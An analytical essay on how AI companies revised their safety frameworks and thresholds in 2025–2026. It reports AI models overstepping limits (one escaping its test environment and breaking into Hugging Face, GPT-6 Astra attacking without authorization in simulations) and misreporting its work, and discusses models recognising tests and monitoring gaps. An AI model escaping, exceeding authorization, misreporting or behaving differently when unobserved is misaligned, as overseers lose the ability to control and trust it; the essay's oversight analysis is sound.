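| Main commitment | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do |
| Stricter safeguards for more capable models | Required of Anthropic, though largely undefined | Recommended to the whole industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause | No general promise to pause alone; an appendix covers commitments related to competitors |
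| Future work | Meet the next safety level | Publish goals that are not binding, and grade progress openly |
| Reporting | No regular risk reports | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its thresholds, one of which was that they had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

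The other reasons were political and practical. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so a company that announced it had crossed a threshold could not expect them to act. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

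The last reason explains why Anthropic might fail to build the safeguards, but it could still have kept its promise by pausing. The real obstacle was that pausing while rivals continued would have put it at a disadvantage. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them again.

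The ambiguity is a better reason, but it could also justify a stricter rule. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can assume that it has, and Anthropic says it did this in unclear cases. It could do so because the third level's safeguards were not too burdensome.

Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Outsiders can at least notice an openly withdrawn promise more easily than a diluted definition. One can infer a parallel between the result and LOS in California, where engineers still calculate the grade but a bad one no longer counts in environmental review.

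The policy then changed about once a month. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the research threshold harder to read but acceptable. He was more worried about the one for biological weapons, because it now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways the model might help.

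### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also wrote that the company had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and was "not a safe AI company".

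The statement doesn't mention the promise to pause, which the center raised in its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the center accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February.

"Weakened" is a fair word for replacing a promise with nonbinding goals, but "quietly" is less so, because Anthropic publicly announced the February change and explained it the same day. "Quietly" fits the later threshold changes somewhat better, since readers had to find them in a changelog or a 186-page report.

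The signatories included leaders of groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories run other AI companies. They can't all have wanted Anthropic to restore its promise. Their signatures are good evidence that people with very different views distrust Anthropic's reputation for safety, but do little to show that they agree on what its policy should be.

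Criticism of this kind also falls hardest on companies that promised to pause, because other companies have no such promise to withdraw. The signatories' answer was that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its business. If the promise helped the company attract staff and investors, they have a reason to object when the company withdraws it.

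### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company rated each model's risk from low to critical, after taking safeguards into account. It could not release a model rated above medium, and had to stop developing one rated critical. In April 2025 OpenAI switched to rating capabilities, with safeguards as a separate requirement. It could then release a model with a "High" capability only with safeguards in place, and could continue developing one with a "Critical" capability only if safeguards were also in place during development.

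The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

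OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that uses about 20% more computation and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it had not been monitoring that model. Safety frameworks generally have this weakness when they base protection on a capability estimate, because a model that the company underestimates gets too little protection.

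In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run could continue. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use to argue that something is safe enough. The proposal would move the check from release to training and replace a threshold with an argument that somebody has to judge.

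Google DeepMind has mostly expanded what its framework covers. The first version, from May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" for several kinds of risk. A February 2025 revision added recommended security levels, but presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and did more to address models that might resist their operators' control.

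### When a score no longer settles the question

Safety frameworks depend on tests, and those tests saturate as other benchmarks do. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, basing this on the general trend in AI progress, mistakes it had seen the model make, and a little extra information from Anthropic.

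Different tests can also rank models differently. METR found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But Mowshowitz reports that on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Mythos Preview 54.8%. If the threshold for automated research had been 52% on that test, only the older model would have crossed it.

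Companies therefore describe risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models acting independently as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report rated a similar risk as "low", one step higher. According to Mowshowitz, the report's arguments again supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. That choice was cautious, but outsiders can't check it as they could check whether a score is above 60%.

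### What a good result means if the model suspects a test

A test is also less informative if the model may recognize that it is being tested. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often appeared aware that it was in a simulation.

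Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. Normally, the tester could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. With 40 clean runs, the tester can only be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 7% of such cases. The tester would need about 25,000 runs in total to get 1,000 without suspicion.

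This calculation assumes that suspicion might change the model's behavior. A model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and it might behave just as well either way. A good result from a model that suspects a test is still some evidence of good behavior, but it doesn't show whether the model would behave as well if it thought no one was checking. Suspicion does less to weaken the evidence from a bad result, because a model that misbehaves despite suspecting a test has clearly failed.

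### METR agrees with Anthropic, for an uncomfortable reason

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" as of July 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this rating was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

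They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for the "low" rating matters because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. A rating based on limited capabilities may no longer hold for the next release, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse. If the rating had been based on good safeguards, it might also have applied to a somewhat stronger model.

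In November, METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This supports Anthropic's complaint that its thresholds are ambiguous, and means that the wording of a threshold can decide whether a model counts as having crossed it.

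### A test that stopped a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Astra did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized task and accurately reported what it had done.

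This decision hurt OpenAI. Jackson notes that it came a day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that treated its safety tests as publicity would have had good reason to release the model anyway. The case is therefore better evidence that the tests affect decisions than a long list of models that passed them would be.

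But comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak standard if the predecessor also has problems. Jackson points out that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, attacked without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would have allowed another model that behaved the same way.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it. A competitor with the same test results might have gone ahead, and no public authority had to approve either choice. This objection applies to every framework in which the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

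### How can an outsider tell a better metric from a weaker one?

A company may relax a threshold because it has learned that the old one was wrong, or simply because it wants to release a model. Four signs, inferred from the cases above, could help an outsider tell which reason applies, though some are easier to fake than others.

In February, Anthropic published its reasons for its new policy on the day the policy took effect, so outsiders could criticize the decision but not influence it. California's SB 53 also requires only a justification within 30 days of a major change to a framework. OpenAI announced its rewrite in advance, but announcing a change is not the same as asking for comments. A company can easily write good reasons for a decision it has already made, so its reasons would be more convincing if it had specified, when it first set the threshold, what evidence would change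 its mind.

Reporting old and new results together is harder to fake. A company might, for example, replace a test of biological knowledge with a harder one and lower the threshold from 60% to 50%.

| Invented example | Old test (threshold 60%) | New test (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45%, below | 20%, below |
| Model B | 70%, above | 40%, below |
| Model C | 85%, above | 65%, above |

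Only model B needs safeguards under the old rule but not under the new one. The change might still be right, because the old test may have been too easy, but readers now know which model to ask about. Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which changed the most. Comparing the wording is useful, but it doesn't show which models a revision moves across a threshold.

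METR's reviews of Anthropic show both the value and the limits of outside review. The October review was published without redactions, including its unflattering conclusions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. However, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers often can't see why METR reached its conclusions.

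Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it has publicly questioned Anthropic's methods, which suggests that its reviews are more than a formality.

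Outsiders can also grade companies without special access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran broader tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. But graders have their own views about what safety requires. Mistral, the French company that came last, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

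The most useful sign of a company's motives is probably whether the change permits something it had already planned, because its plans are better evidence than its explanations. This sign can still mislead, since people often notice a bad threshold only when it is about to apply. Anthropic said it was changing its policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not name any pending model that the old rule would have stopped. But it planned to keep building stronger models, and the promise to pause could have stopped those.

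OpenAI began its rewrite when GPT-6 Astra was close to the Critical threshold, which is reason for suspicion, but it also slowed the model's training and added expensive monitoring. It released Astra the following month. Outsiders would need to know whether new safeguards had satisfied the old rule, further tests had put the model below the threshold, or OpenAI had changed the rule.

Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a particular model is waiting, and should sometimes accept the consequences of a rule they have come to think is wrong. A company could do this by holding the waiting model to the old threshold and applying the new one only to the next model.
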